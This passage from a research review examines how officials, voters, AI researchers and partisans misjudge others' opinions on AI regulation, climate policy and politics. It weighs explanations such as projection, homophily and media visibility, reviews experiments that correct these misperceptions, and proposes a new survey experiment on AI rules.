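Only 5% of the people Furnas and LaPira invited took part, and those who did may be unusual. This is a bigger problem for the 13.7-point average error than for the difference between supporters and opponents. Respondents were also guessing the opinions of the public, but the comparison poll covered likely voters, so some of the average error may reflect differences between likely voters and the public.

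*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018) found a similar pattern among congressional aides, who tended to think constituents agreed with them even when they didn't. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information also misjudged their constituents more. By analogy, an aide who hears about AI mainly from technology companies might underestimate how many voters want to regulate those companies, but the study did not test this.

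### Climate opinion in the United States and China

*Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) used six surveys from the United States and China to compare ordinary citizens with political and intellectual elites. All the groups underestimated how many people held pro-climate views. Their estimates also leaned toward their own opinions, so false consensus occurred alongside a shared error, as it had among the students asked to advertise Joe's.

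Mildenberger and Tingley then ran an experiment in which respondents' support for pro-climate policies rose after they updated their beliefs about what others thought. This suggests that misjudging others can reduce support for a policy as well as conceal it, though it doesn't show that a legislator would vote differently.

A similar error could affect agreements on AI. If Americans wrongly believe that the Chinese public opposes strict AI rules, they may expect China to reject or ignore a treaty, and people in China could make the same mistake about Americans. Testing these hypotheses would require asking each public to estimate the other's views on AI rules.

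### What local US officials think about AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials of American counties, towns and cities before and after ChatGPT came out, with 524 respondents in 2022 and a different sample of 504 in 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

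These figures measure officials' own opinions. Hatz and colleagues asked officials what they expected AI to do to their communities, which policies would benefit the country, and whether they felt informed enough to make decisions about AI. They don't describe any questions asking officials to estimate their constituents' views. The figures therefore don't show whether officials who wanted regulation in 2023 thought most voters agreed with them.

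There is no measurement of officials' average estimate of public support for a particular AI rule. Pilet and colleagues' interviews don't provide one for Europe, because they ended in 2019 and covered other subjects. A useful survey would ask legislators and regulators in Washington, London or Brussels for their own opinion of the rule and their estimate of public support for it.

Studies of other issues support conflicting predictions about how officials would judge public opinion on AI regulation. If officials guessed 45% for every policy, they would underestimate support for more AI regulation by 21 points, since 66% of Americans wanted more in Navigator Research's October 2026 poll. But if officials assume the public shares their views, and most officials favor regulation, their guesses could be too high. For example, if 74% of officials favored a rule and guessed 10 points too high,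 while the rest opposed it and guessed 10 points too low, they would overestimate support by about 5 points on average.

### Are politicians out of step with voters on AI?

Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on a poll in which more people supported AI guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. She says the results show a disconnect between voters and people in power, who have made competition with China a main driver of AI policy.

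The poll is weak evidence for this. A voter can want guardrails and also want the United States to stay ahead, so the ranking doesn't show which she would choose if she could have only one. A poll of voters also doesn't show what officials believe voters want. The local officials in Hatz and colleagues' survey mostly favored regulation, so at least in 2023 they seemed to agree with the public on whether to regulate AI. Members of Congress may differ from them, and 57% of the local officials thought their governments were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

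The poll's sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, represents actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. It therefore has reason to choose favorable wording and publicize the answers that help its case, though this doesn't make the results false. "Guardrails" is an appealing word, and people can endorse it without accepting any drawbacks. The officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues were similarly enthusiastic about regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", which 72% supported. Only 52% supported auditing hiring systems for bias, and more opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial recognition.

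Wording that inflates support can also make officials look mistaken when they aren't. Suppose 80% of voters say they want AI companies to test their products for safety, but only 60% do when the question mentions higher prices. If an official is thinking of higher prices and guesses 60%, the guess will seem 20 points too low when researchers compare it with the first poll. Broockman and Skovron had the opposite mismatch in a 2012 pilot survey. They asked politicians about support for universal health care, but the closest poll question added "even if it means raising taxes".

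In Pew's 2024 survey, 58% of the public worried more about too little AI regulation than too much, so the majority support for stricter AI rules is probably not just a product of loaded questions.

### Why policy might differ from the polls

When a government doesn't adopt a rule that a majority wants, its officials may still know what voters think. The table lists four possible explanations for a legislator's vote against a popular AI rule and how one might recognize each.

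| Explanation | The legislator's estimate of public support | What would probably change the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Too low | An accurate poll |
| Lobbying | May be accurate | Less pressure from companies, or more from the other side |
| Low priority for voters | Accurate, but the legislator expects few people to vote on the issue | Voters starting to choose candidates for their position on AI |
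| Knowing disagreement | Accurate | Better arguments for the rule |

The public may well support AI regulation without making it a priority. Only 21% of people in the Navigator poll put AI among the five issues the government should focus on, so at most about a third of those who wanted more regulation also considered AI a top issue. Legislators who vote against more regulation may have judged correctly that few of these supporters will punish them for it.

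The explanations can also work together. The study of congressional aides suggests that lobbying may operate partly through misperception, if the groups that supply information also distort aides' idea of what constituents want. If opponents of a rule give low estimates of its support, that alone wouldn't show which view led to the other, since a legislator might oppose a rule because he thinks it is unpopular, or think it is unpopular because he opposes it.

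Another possibility is that legislators share voters' view that AI needs rules but can't agree on a bill. Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 AI-related bills in 2023, 14 of which became law, and that lack of consensus was an obstacle in Congress.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know each legislator's own opinion of a rule, how much public support they think it has, and how many voters they think would choose a candidate because of it. They would also need records of the legislator's lobbyist meetings and campaign donations. They could then give accurate polling data to a randomly chosen half of the legislators and compare how the two halves voted. If the data made legislators who had underestimated support more likely to vote for the rule, misperception was part of the cause.

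If the polling data made no difference, it would become more likely that officials give the issue low priority, are influenced by lobbying, or knowingly disagree with the public. The political scientist Adam Thal studied a different kind of belief and found that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially. According to the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, correcting this mistake did not change the politicians' opinions.

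## Why the errors arise

Most NLP researchers rejected the scaling claim, and about two thirds of Americans supported a carbon tax, yet both groups underestimated how many people agreed with them. These errors count against the two most obvious explanations, that people project their own views onto others and that they mostly know people like themselves, because either one should raise a majority's estimate of its own side.

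### Projection

If people project, meaning they start from their own opinion when they guess what others think, their estimates should show false consensus, with supporters of a policy estimating more support for it than opponents do. Furnas and LaPira's survey of policy professionals fits this well, as supporters' and opponents' estimates were about 20 points apart. But when Americans judged support for climate policy, the two parties' estimates differed much less than that and shared a much larger error. NLP researchers' average guess about their peers' views on scaling was also wrong in the opposite direction from the one projection predicts.

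*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) gives some indirect evidence about projection. It uses a survey from 125 countries in which respondents said whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, then guessed how many others in their country would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people thought only 43% were. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four language models to predict the average guess in each country. The prompts ranged from the country's name alone to a list of facts that included how many people were actually willing.

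Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best model, was off by about 5 points when given all the facts, roughly as accurate as a statistical regression, and by 7.6 points when given only the country's name. Removing the true share of willing people from the full prompt raised Claude's error by 1.5 points and that of Llama 4 Maverick, the next best model, by 2.2. Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models captured the psychological process behind the human guesses, which they describe as projection with a downward bias.

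The results are weak evidence about whether people project their own willingness to pay onto others. In countries where more people are willing to pay, more people can project that willingness, but people there also meet more willing neighbors, so average guesses would be higher even if nobody projected. Detecting projection requires comparing willing and unwilling people within the same country, but Powdthavee and Geiger analyzed only country averages.

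An accurate prediction also doesn't require any understanding of psychology. Subtracting 29 points from the true share in every country would typically give an error of about 7 points, judging from how much the gaps vary between countries. Powdthavee and Geiger also can't fully rule out that the models saw the survey's results in training. When they gave the models false figures for willingness, Claude's error rose by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. According to their methods section, the false figure for a mostly willing country was 15%, which should have badly misled a model that relied on it.

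### Like-minded networks

*Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, could produce the errors that Sparkman and colleagues had found. In the paper's models, each person either supports or opposes a policy and estimates support for it by averaging their own opinion with those of the people they know.

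Suppose 200 people support a policy and 100 oppose it. Any two people on the same side have a 60% chance of knowing each other, and any two on opposite sides have a 30% chance. A typical supporter then knows about 120 supporters and 30 opponents, and estimates support at 80%. A typical opponent knows about 60 of each and estimates 50%. True support is 67%, so supporters guess 13 points too high and opponents 17 points too low. But there are twice as many supporters, so the average guess is 70%, slightly above the truth.

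Homophily therefore produces false consensus easily, but it doesn't make supporters underestimate their own side. For the supporters in this example to guess 40%, each would have to know about 20 supporters and 30 opponents, which means their chance of knowing one another would have to fall to 10%. Supporters of climate policy would then be three times as likely to know any given opponent as any given supporter, which is hard to believe.

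Landgren and colleagues tried many combinations of homophily levels for supporters and opponents. Only about 3% produced an average underestimate of 25 to 30 points, close to the survey's. In a second model, where people who already have many connections attract more, about 6% did. In the combinations that came this close, opponents connected mostly with each other, while supporters mixed widely or even preferred opponents. Studies disagree on whether the two sides differ in this way. Some find that conservatives on social media keep more to their own side, and others find that liberals are more likely to avoid or block people they disagree with.

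Adding rescaling made the survey's pattern easier to reproduce. But in the main comparisons, which used defaults of 33%, 50% and 67%, errors above 20 points still occurred only when supporters preferred opponents' company. A low enough default could produce the errors without any homophily, but Landgren and colleagues warn that it is circular to infer a low default from people's errors and then use it to explain them. The same objection applies to the default of 27% that fits the climate estimates. Law and colleagues' finding that people guess about 40% for many other popular policies partly answers it, because that figure comes from different questions.

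Homophily has the same problem as projection in explaining the NLP researchers' errors. Skeptics who mostly knew other skeptics should have underestimated belief in scaling rather than overestimated it. Homophily may better explain errors between the rival camps of experts, since Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with their own side. It predicts that safety researchers overestimate how many AI researchers share their worries and that ethics researchers underestimate that number. Roytburg and Miller did not collect the guesses needed to test this prediction.

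### Who gets seen

In Landgren and colleagues' simulations, making opponents more prominent did produce the errors. They swapped the network positions of the best-connected supporters and the least-connected opponents. After they had swapped fewer than 10% of the people, both sides underestimated support, and opponents underestimated it more, as in the real survey. This happened even though both sides were equally inclined to connect with like-minded people.

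The swaps represent media coverage that gives opponents too much space, but it is unclear whether climate coverage does this. Landgren and colleagues cite a television study that found CNN's coverage of climate policy overwhelmingly positive and Fox News's overwhelmingly critical, with no clear overall bias against the policies. News coverage could also mislead people by presenting every dispute as evenly split. That would pull guesses toward 50%, as rescaling does, so researchers couldn't distinguish the two explanations using a single question.

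People seem to mistake a vocal minority for a large group. In three surveys of 1,090 Americans in total, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025, *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*) found that people thought about 41% of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments, when about 3% had. Those accounts wrote a third of everything on the site. People in the first survey estimated that share fairly well, at 38%.

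Rescaling with g = 0.5 would turn 3% into 15%, which explains part of the error. The error also depends on how toxicity is defined. If a comment counts as toxic when half of readers would find it so, instead of nine in ten, the true share is 33% and the error falls to about 8 points. But participants in one of the surveys could tell which comments met the stricter definition, and they still guessed 45%.

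No one seems to have made a similar count of the accounts that post about AI risk. There are better measurements for the news, although most cover AI in general:

- In British coverage, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a third of articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk.
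- In Canada, The Conversation's *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* reports that the name of one computer scientist, Yoshua Bengio, appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles.
- In the New York Times in early 2024, 67% of the people quoted in a sample of articles on AI worked in commercial technology, as Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found.

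*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) classified 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Eleven stressed long-term or existential risk, 31 stressed short-term risk, and 32 did not make risk a central argument. No politician or computer scientist wrote any of the eleven, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four. A reader who took these articles as a sample of expert opinion would have read that mathematician several times but no computer scientist who shared his view.

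The most widely reported estimates of extinction risk are also high. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Musk, while the median AI expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament said 3%. Middle positions may be hard to see as well. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 are pessimistic, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral. But in the study by Bao and colleagues, 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

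None of these sources measured what readers came to believe. Visibility could also distort beliefs about AI researchers in either direction, since industry sources may make them look more enthusiastic than they are and famous warnings may make them look more alarmed. Visibility would explain the direction of the scaling error if believers in scaling were more vocal than skeptics in 2022. Testing this would require asking NLP researchers which people's talks, papers and posts they had been following.

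### Stereotypes about who belongs

People may also misjudge a group's opinions because they are wrong about who is in it. In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) asked 1,000 Americans to estimate what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups typical of that party. These questions did not cover opinions. The last column below applies the rescaling formula with g = 0.25 and a default of 50%, and is not from their paper.

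| Group | True share | Average estimate | Rescaling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are Black | 23.9% | 41.9% | 43% |
| Democrats who belong to a union | 10.5% | 39.3% | 37% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3% | 31.7% | 34% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 28.7% | 36% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 2.2% | 38.2% | 28% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34.3% | 41.6% | 46% |
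| Republicans who live in the South | 35.7% | 40.4% | 46% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 21.3% | 39.1% | 42% |

Rescaling predicts every estimate to within about 7 points except the one for rich Republicans, so people who are merely unsure about percentages could have produced most of the table. The case for stereotypes rests more on Ahler and Sood's other results. In a follow-up experiment, people thought these groups made up a larger share of the party than of the population, and their errors about the party were also larger. People also underestimated groups that don't fit the party's image. They thought 19% of Republicans earned under $50,000, when 41% did, and that 16% were aged 18 to 39, when 33% were.

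Paying people small amounts for accuracy did not reduce the errors, and neither did telling them each group's share of the population. However, the experiment had fewer than 100 people in each condition, so it could have missed modest effects. People made larger errors about the other party than about their own. For seven of the eight groups, the people who followed politics most closely overestimated the most, which suggests that they learned the stereotypes from the news.

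Misjudging who belongs to a party could lead people to misjudge its members' opinions. In a 2015 California poll, people with the most exaggerated picture of the Democrats' membership estimated the share of Democrats who took liberal positions to be 13 percentage points higher than people with the least exaggerated picture did. This is only a correlation, and believing that Democrats are very liberal might also lead people to overestimate how many of them are union members, for example.

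The same thing could happen with AI researchers. In Pew's survey, 60% of academic experts and 39% of those at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, as did 55% of all experts. Suppose a New York Times reader assumes that 67% of AI experts work at companies, the same share as among those the paper quoted, and that the rest are academics. Even if she knows the figure for each group, she will estimate the overall figure at 46%, 9 points too low. Nobody seems to have asked the public where they think AI researchers work.

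### Money and official positions

People may mistake an organization's spending or official position for its members' opinions. If so, their guesses should match the organization's priorities, as effective altruists' guesses matched funding in AE Studio's survey. The errors of congressional aides who relied on business and conservative groups may have a similar cause.

Voters may judge a party's members by its leaders, or take the lack of a law as a sign that few people want one. Judging members by their leaders isn't always a mistake, though, because members sometimes adopt their leaders' views. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research that found Swedish voters in the 1980s followed their party's representatives on computers and robotics, rather than the reverse. Someone who judged the voters by the politicians would have become more accurate over time.

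### Out-of-date beliefs

When a group's opinion changes quickly, others' beliefs about it can become outdated. Their estimates should then err toward the group's older opinion, and the errors should shrink once opinion settles. Anyone who in 2023 still assumed that local US officials supported AI regulation at the 2022 level would have underestimated their support by 18 points.

Outdated impressions probably couldn't cause a very large error about American public opinion, at least recently. Someone who correctly estimated support for more regulation in December 2025 and kept that estimate would have been only 6 points off in October 2026. An error as large as those about climate policy would need another cause, or beliefs that were many years out of date.

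A delay in noticing that opinions have changed might also explain why the effective altruists' predictions resembled older surveys of their movement, but so might an unrepresentative sample. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to survey the same population repeatedly, each time asking people for their own opinions and their guesses about others' opinions.

### The causes compared

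In the table, "tested" means researchers have data that bear directly on whether the cause explains the error. Those data may show that it doesn't, as they did for projection and the scaling error. The table marks politicians "tested" under unequal visibility because Pilet and colleagues checked whether conservatives contact politicians more often. "Suggested" means some evidence fits the cause but other explanations remain open. "Untested" means the studies of that case discussed above did not test the cause.

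Of the 42 cells for AI, 38 are untested. Four of the seven AI cases (the rival camps, researchers and the public, voters on the parties, and officials) don't yet have an error measured in percentage points to explain.

| Case | Projection | Like-minded networks | Unequal visibility | Stereotypes of membership | Institutional cues | Out-of-date beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | | | | | | |
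| NLP researchers on scaling | Tested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Effective altruists and alignment researchers on their communities | Untested | Untested | Suggested | Untested | Suggested | Suggested |
| Rival camps of AI experts | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| AI researchers and the public | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
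| Citizens on how much others like AI | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Voters on each party's view of AI regulation | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Officials on voters' view of AI regulation | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| **Comparison cases** | | | | | | |
| Americans on support for climate policy | Tested | Tested | Suggested | Untested | Untested | Suggested |
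| Americans on who belongs to each party | Untested | Suggested | Suggested | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| Politicians and policy staff on other issues | Tested | Untested | Tested | Untested | Suggested | Untested |

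## What reduces the errors

The obvious way to correct people's misjudgments of another group's opinions is to show them that group's poll results. This can work even if nobody knows what caused the error, but studies use different tests of whether it worked. Suppose an AI safety researcher guesses that 20% of AI ethics researchers want the government to license large models, then learns that 60% do. She may guess better next time, feel less hostile toward ethics researchers, change her own mind about licensing, or write to an ethics researcher about a joint proposal, and any of these could happen without the others.

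No published experiment seems to have corrected people's beliefs about what others think of AI risk or regulation. The experiments on AI adoption concerned how much other people like the technology. Most of the evidence on what reduces these errors comes from American party politics.

### Correcting beliefs about the other party

Lees and Cikara tested a correction on 1,122 Democrats and Republicans. Participants first estimated how much the other party's members would dislike a hostile move by the participants' own party. The control group then saw their own estimates again. A second group also saw how much the other party's members had actually disliked the move, and a third saw the real figures for both parties. Everyone then rated, on a scale up to 100, how much they agreed that the other party was purposely obstructing the process.

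Seeing the other party's real figure lowered that rating by about 4 points, with a plausible range of half a point to nearly 8. Also showing people their own party's figure made no detectable difference. The correction had more effect on people whose estimates had been further off. Lees and Cikara didn't ask for a second estimate, so the experiment shows a small drop in suspicion but doesn't measure whether people's estimates became more accurate.

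A week later, 73% of participants answered a follow-up question about obstruction in general, and the effect was no longer detectable. The effect may have faded, but the follow-up was too small to show this. With about 270 people left in each group, it had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

Ruggeri and colleagues (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using a local political or social divide in each. People again misjudged the other group, and the correction made them less suspicious of its motives. Druckman (2022), in *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy*, reports that the correction worked in 25 of the 26 countries. The effect is therefore not limited to American parties, though these results don't show how long it lasts.

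Corrections have also changed people's own opinions. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022), Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other side's support for political violence by 245% to 442%. Some participants then saw the real level next to their own estimate. Their own support for violence, or their willingness to take part in it, was lower than in a control group, and the difference in willingness was still there a month later. The correction did not make them like the other party more.

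Druckman puts the reductions at 29% and 44%, but from a low starting level. In a later study with a similar measure, the average was about 11 on a scale of 0 to 100, so the same percentage reductions would be 3 to 5 points. Mernyk and colleagues also didn't pay participants for accuracy, so some of the wild estimates may have been expressions of anger. One of their two experiments included only strong partisans.

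*Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a similar result among Jewish and Arab citizens, who became more opposed to violence after learning that the other group overwhelmingly opposed it.

Beliefs about opponents should matter so much to support for violence because, as Druckman explains, people mostly support it as protection against an opponent who they think will strike first. If the opponent has no such plans, that reason disappears. Some opinions about AI may also depend on what others would do. An engineer might favor a slowdown only if rival companies would accept one too, and learning that their employees want one could change her mind. But someone who opposes a licensing law because he thinks it would entrench the largest companies has no such reason to change his mind when he hears that the law is popular.

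### Comparing 25 treatments

Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu compared corrections with other approaches in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They invited academics and campaigners to propose treatments, received 252 proposals, and tested 25 of them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. All three outcomes in the table use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average in the control group | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction (points) |
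|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 |

Corrections were among the best treatments for undemocratic practices and violence. The best treatment for dislike of the other party was a video of friendly contact between opponents. A group that wants AI ethics and safety researchers to get along may therefore do better by introducing them to each other than by sending them poll results.

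The subject of the correction mattered too. Participants became less willing to support undemocratic practices after learning that the other side valued democracy more than they had thought. Of the 25 treatments, the closest to a correction about AI regulation was a chatbot that corrected beliefs about the other side's policy views. It ranked in the weaker half at reducing both dislike of the other side and support for undemocratic practices. Voelkel and colleagues wanted to learn which general strategies work, not to find treatments with lasting effects from a single viewing.

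People also misjudge their own side, and correcting that may help. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes three studies by You and Lee, who found that partisans felt more pressure from their own party to hate the other one than most members personally wanted. Correcting this belief reduced both hostility and support for violence. The counterpart in AI would be to tell ethics researchers how their own colleagues regard safety researchers, though nobody has measured whether ethics researchers misjudge this.

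### When corrections fail

Dias, Aarslew and colleagues are much more pessimistic about corrections in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (2024). They surveyed 9,810 American partisans repeatedly over a year and found that a person's estimates of the other party often moved by 16 to 23 points between surveys, while hostility stayed fairly stable. They infer that these beliefs are too weakly held to be an important cause of hostility, and that for many people ordinary fluctuation would outweigh the effect of a correction within a month.

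The inference isn't certain, because some of that movement may come from carelessness or trouble with percentages, and people's beliefs could be steadier than their answers. Dias and colleagues' experiments, with 2,846 people, are stronger evidence. They changed participants' perceptions of who belongs to the other party, what policies its members want, and how much those members support undemocratic practices. None of these changes consistently affected hostility or support for violence or undemocratic practices. Dias and colleagues also pooled 67 statistical tests from earlier studies and judged the evidence for corrections weak.

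This is hard to reconcile with the month-long effect that Mernyk and colleagues found, and somewhat easier to reconcile with the megastudy, where even the best corrections moved people by only a few points. Small effects that depend on the exact message would produce results like these. A correction about AI would probably have a small effect too, if any.

Opponents can also dispute a correction. In July 2022, Druckman tested the correction about violence, and a similar one about undemocratic practices, on 1,384 partisans. The corrections stopped working when they were shown with either a warning that polls are unreliable or information that portrayed the other party in a bad light. Polls on AI regulation would be easy to attack as unreliable, sometimes fairly, because support varies so much with the wording.

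Officials may never look at information meant to correct their views of public opinion. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter report two field experiments in which they invited 2,346 US legislators to use an online dashboard of their own constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it, despite repeated outreach, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

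Yet legislators do sometimes respond to corrections. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found the effect stated in its title. Its correction appeared within a survey, so every legislator who took the survey was shown the figures, whereas legislators in Kalla and Porter's study had to choose to open a dashboard. That can't be the whole explanation, because those who opened the dashboard didn't become more accurate either. Kalla and Porter's correction also concerned legislators' own voters rather than the other party's, and legislators may be surer that they know their own.

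### Support for protecting future generations

Law, Gittle and colleagues ran the experiment closest in subject to AI regulation, after finding that Americans greatly underestimate support for proposals to protect future generations. Their paper covers eight studies with 6,464 participants, but only one tested a correction. In it, 796 Americans estimated public support for ten proposals. About half then saw bar graphs of the real figures. Everyone then estimated support again and gave their own opinion.

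People who had seen the graphs estimated support at 76% on average, compared with 50% in the control group. This was still a little below the real average of more than 80%, so some people either didn't take in the graphs or didn't quite believe them. Their own support was also higher, at 5.03 on a six-point scale compared with 4.71 in the control group. Raising people's estimates of support by 26 percentage points therefore raised their own support by about a third of a point. Mildenberger and Tingley's climate experiment had similarly raised support for policies.

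Law and colleagues measured all of this within minutes, and the control group saw no graphs. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The proposals were also mostly uncontroversial, and people who have barely thought about a proposal have little reason to resist the majority.

None of the ten proposals concerned AI, but a companion survey comes slightly closer. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos found that the average American felt some moral concern for people up to 28 generations ahead but thought that others' concern ended after 21. They suggest that correcting this underestimate might encourage people to push for policies such as curbing the development of dangerous AI. This remains a hypothesis, because the survey neither asked about AI nor tested a correction.

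The same research group also tested a moral argument. Participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path where a child would later walk, then read that harm matters just as much if it happens a century from now. In a nationally representative sample of about 1,000 people, the argument increased concern for future generations but didn't detectably raise support for the proposals. The correction had a larger effect on support, but the two experiments used different samples and proposals, so their effects aren't directly comparable.

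### When true support is lower than people think

Correcting people's estimates of public opinion can hurt a campaign for AI rules, though campaigners may like corrections because they expect the truth to be encouraging. Suppose supporters of a licensing law believe that 80% of the public agree with them, and a good poll finds 55%. Publishing the poll would make their estimates more accurate, but some supporters might give up, and a legislator who had planned to vote for the law might reconsider.

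This could happen in some of the AI cases. Effective altruists overestimated how highly respondents to AE Studio's survey of their community rated work on AI risk, so an accurate correction would make the cause look less popular. Among NLP researchers, a correction about scaling would have embarrassed those who believed in it, because they were a much smaller minority than expected.

Telling people the true figure can also move their estimates in opposite directions. Suppose 66% of the public want more regulation, but half of people guess 40% and the other half guess 80%. The average guess is 60%, so the perception error is −6 points. If everyone accepts the true figure, half raise their estimate by 26 points and half lower it by 14. An experiment that reported only the average change would show a rise of 6 points and hide these larger corrections. It could also miss a rise in support for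 regulation among people who had guessed low if support fell among the others.

Good news might also reduce effort, since a supporter who learns that two thirds of the country agrees with her may decide that the law will pass without her help. None of the experiments described above recorded whether people later voted differently, joined a campaign or contacted a politician. AI groups would be making a mistake if they responded by publishing only the figures that exceed expectations, because people who saw several such announcements would misjudge opinion in new ways and have good reason to distrust the next poll.

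### What AI groups can already do

The NLP survey and AE Studio's surveys showed predicted and actual opinions side by side, which any professional society or conference could copy. It is unknown whether this made anyone more accurate, because the organizers didn't survey their fields again to check. Kalla and Porter's experience suggests that few people will look for a report, so it would probably be better to show respondents their own guesses next to the results, as Mernyk and colleagues did. Organizers could email each respondent this comparison once the survey closes, then ask a random sample of the field to guess again a year later.

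Repeating the survey also keeps the correction from going out of date and misleading people when opinion changes quickly, as it did among local US officials. The new survey should use the same wording and recruit people in the same way, because a change in the questions or in who answers can look like a change of opinion.

Structured debate is slower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, it helped the two sides understand each other but did not bring them to agreement. A future version could easily measure perception errors by asking each side to guess the other's median forecast before the first conversation and again at the end. But debate takes so much of each participant's time that it can reach only a few dozen influential people, not a whole profession.

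### Open letters

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 of them had signed at launch. That number alone would correct the impression of an employee who agreed with the letter but thought that hardly any of her colleagues did. She might learn from an anonymous poll that many colleagues agree in private, but a public list of signatures also shows that people are willing to say so openly, and everyone who reads it knows that others have read it too. That could matter a great deal if employees have been keeping quiet only because everyone else was.

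The first signatures are the hardest to get. Suppose 100 employees all agree with a letter. One will sign it alone, a second will sign if one other person has, a third if two others have, and so on. All 100 sign. But if the first employee is on vacation, nobody does. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example like this in 1978 to explain riots.) Organizers can avoid this problem by collecting signatures privately and promising to publish them only if enough people sign.

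The example also shows why signatures can't measure opinion. The other 99 employees hold the same views in both cases, but the letter gets 100 signatures in one and none in the other. People who don't sign may disagree with the letter, but they may also not have heard of it, fear for their jobs, object to one sentence, or dislike open letters. If 1,000 of a company's 5,000 employees sign and all of them mean it, support could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

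A public letter can correct one misperception by showing an employee who thought she was alone that some colleagues share her view, but it can also create new ones. A newspaper reader may conclude that nearly everyone who works on AI agrees with the signers, and an executive may conclude that everyone who didn't sign is content. To test these conclusions, someone would have to poll a random sample of employees anonymously, asking for their own opinion, their guess about their colleagues' opinions, and whether they signed.

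### An experiment on AI regulation

A survey company could run the missing experiment with American voters. It would first ask a representative sample of Democrats and Republicans whether they support one specific rule, such as requiring AI companies to let outside auditors test their most powerful models before release. A second sample would then estimate support for the rule in each party, along with some neutral percentages like the share of Americans who own a pet.

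The researchers would then randomly divide the second sample into three groups:

- The correction group sees both parties' real support for the rule next to their own estimates.
- The control group sees the real figures for the neutral questions instead, so they also find out how wrong they were about something.
- The third group sees the correction along with a statement from an opponent of the rule who disputes the poll, since voters would probably hear one in real life.

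Everyone would then estimate support for the rule again, and for a related rule whose true figure they hadn't seen. The second estimate is important because participants could get the first one right just by remembering the number from the previous screen. They would next rate the other party's voters and say whether they themselves support the rule. The survey would then offer them a link for writing to their member of Congress, for or against the rule, and record who used it. A month later, the researchers would ask for the estimates and opinions again.

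The number of participants depends on which outcome the researchers want to detect. For the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect, they need roughly

people per group = 16 / d²,

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The correction by Law and colleagues changed people's own opinions by 0.37 standard deviations, which would take about 120 people per group to detect. Lees and Cikara's effect on suspicion was about 0.16, which takes about 625. If that effect halved within a month and 73% of people came back, each group would have to start with about 3,400 people. This is expensive but possible, since the megastudy had three times as many participants as all three groups would need together.

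Alignment researchers could repeat only part of Law and colleagues' experiment on themselves. The correction changed people's estimates by 1.37 standard deviations, which even a small workshop could detect. But it changed their own opinions by less than half a standard deviation. AE Studio's survey of the field reached about 125 researchers, and that many, split into two groups, would be just about enough to detect a change of half a standard deviation.
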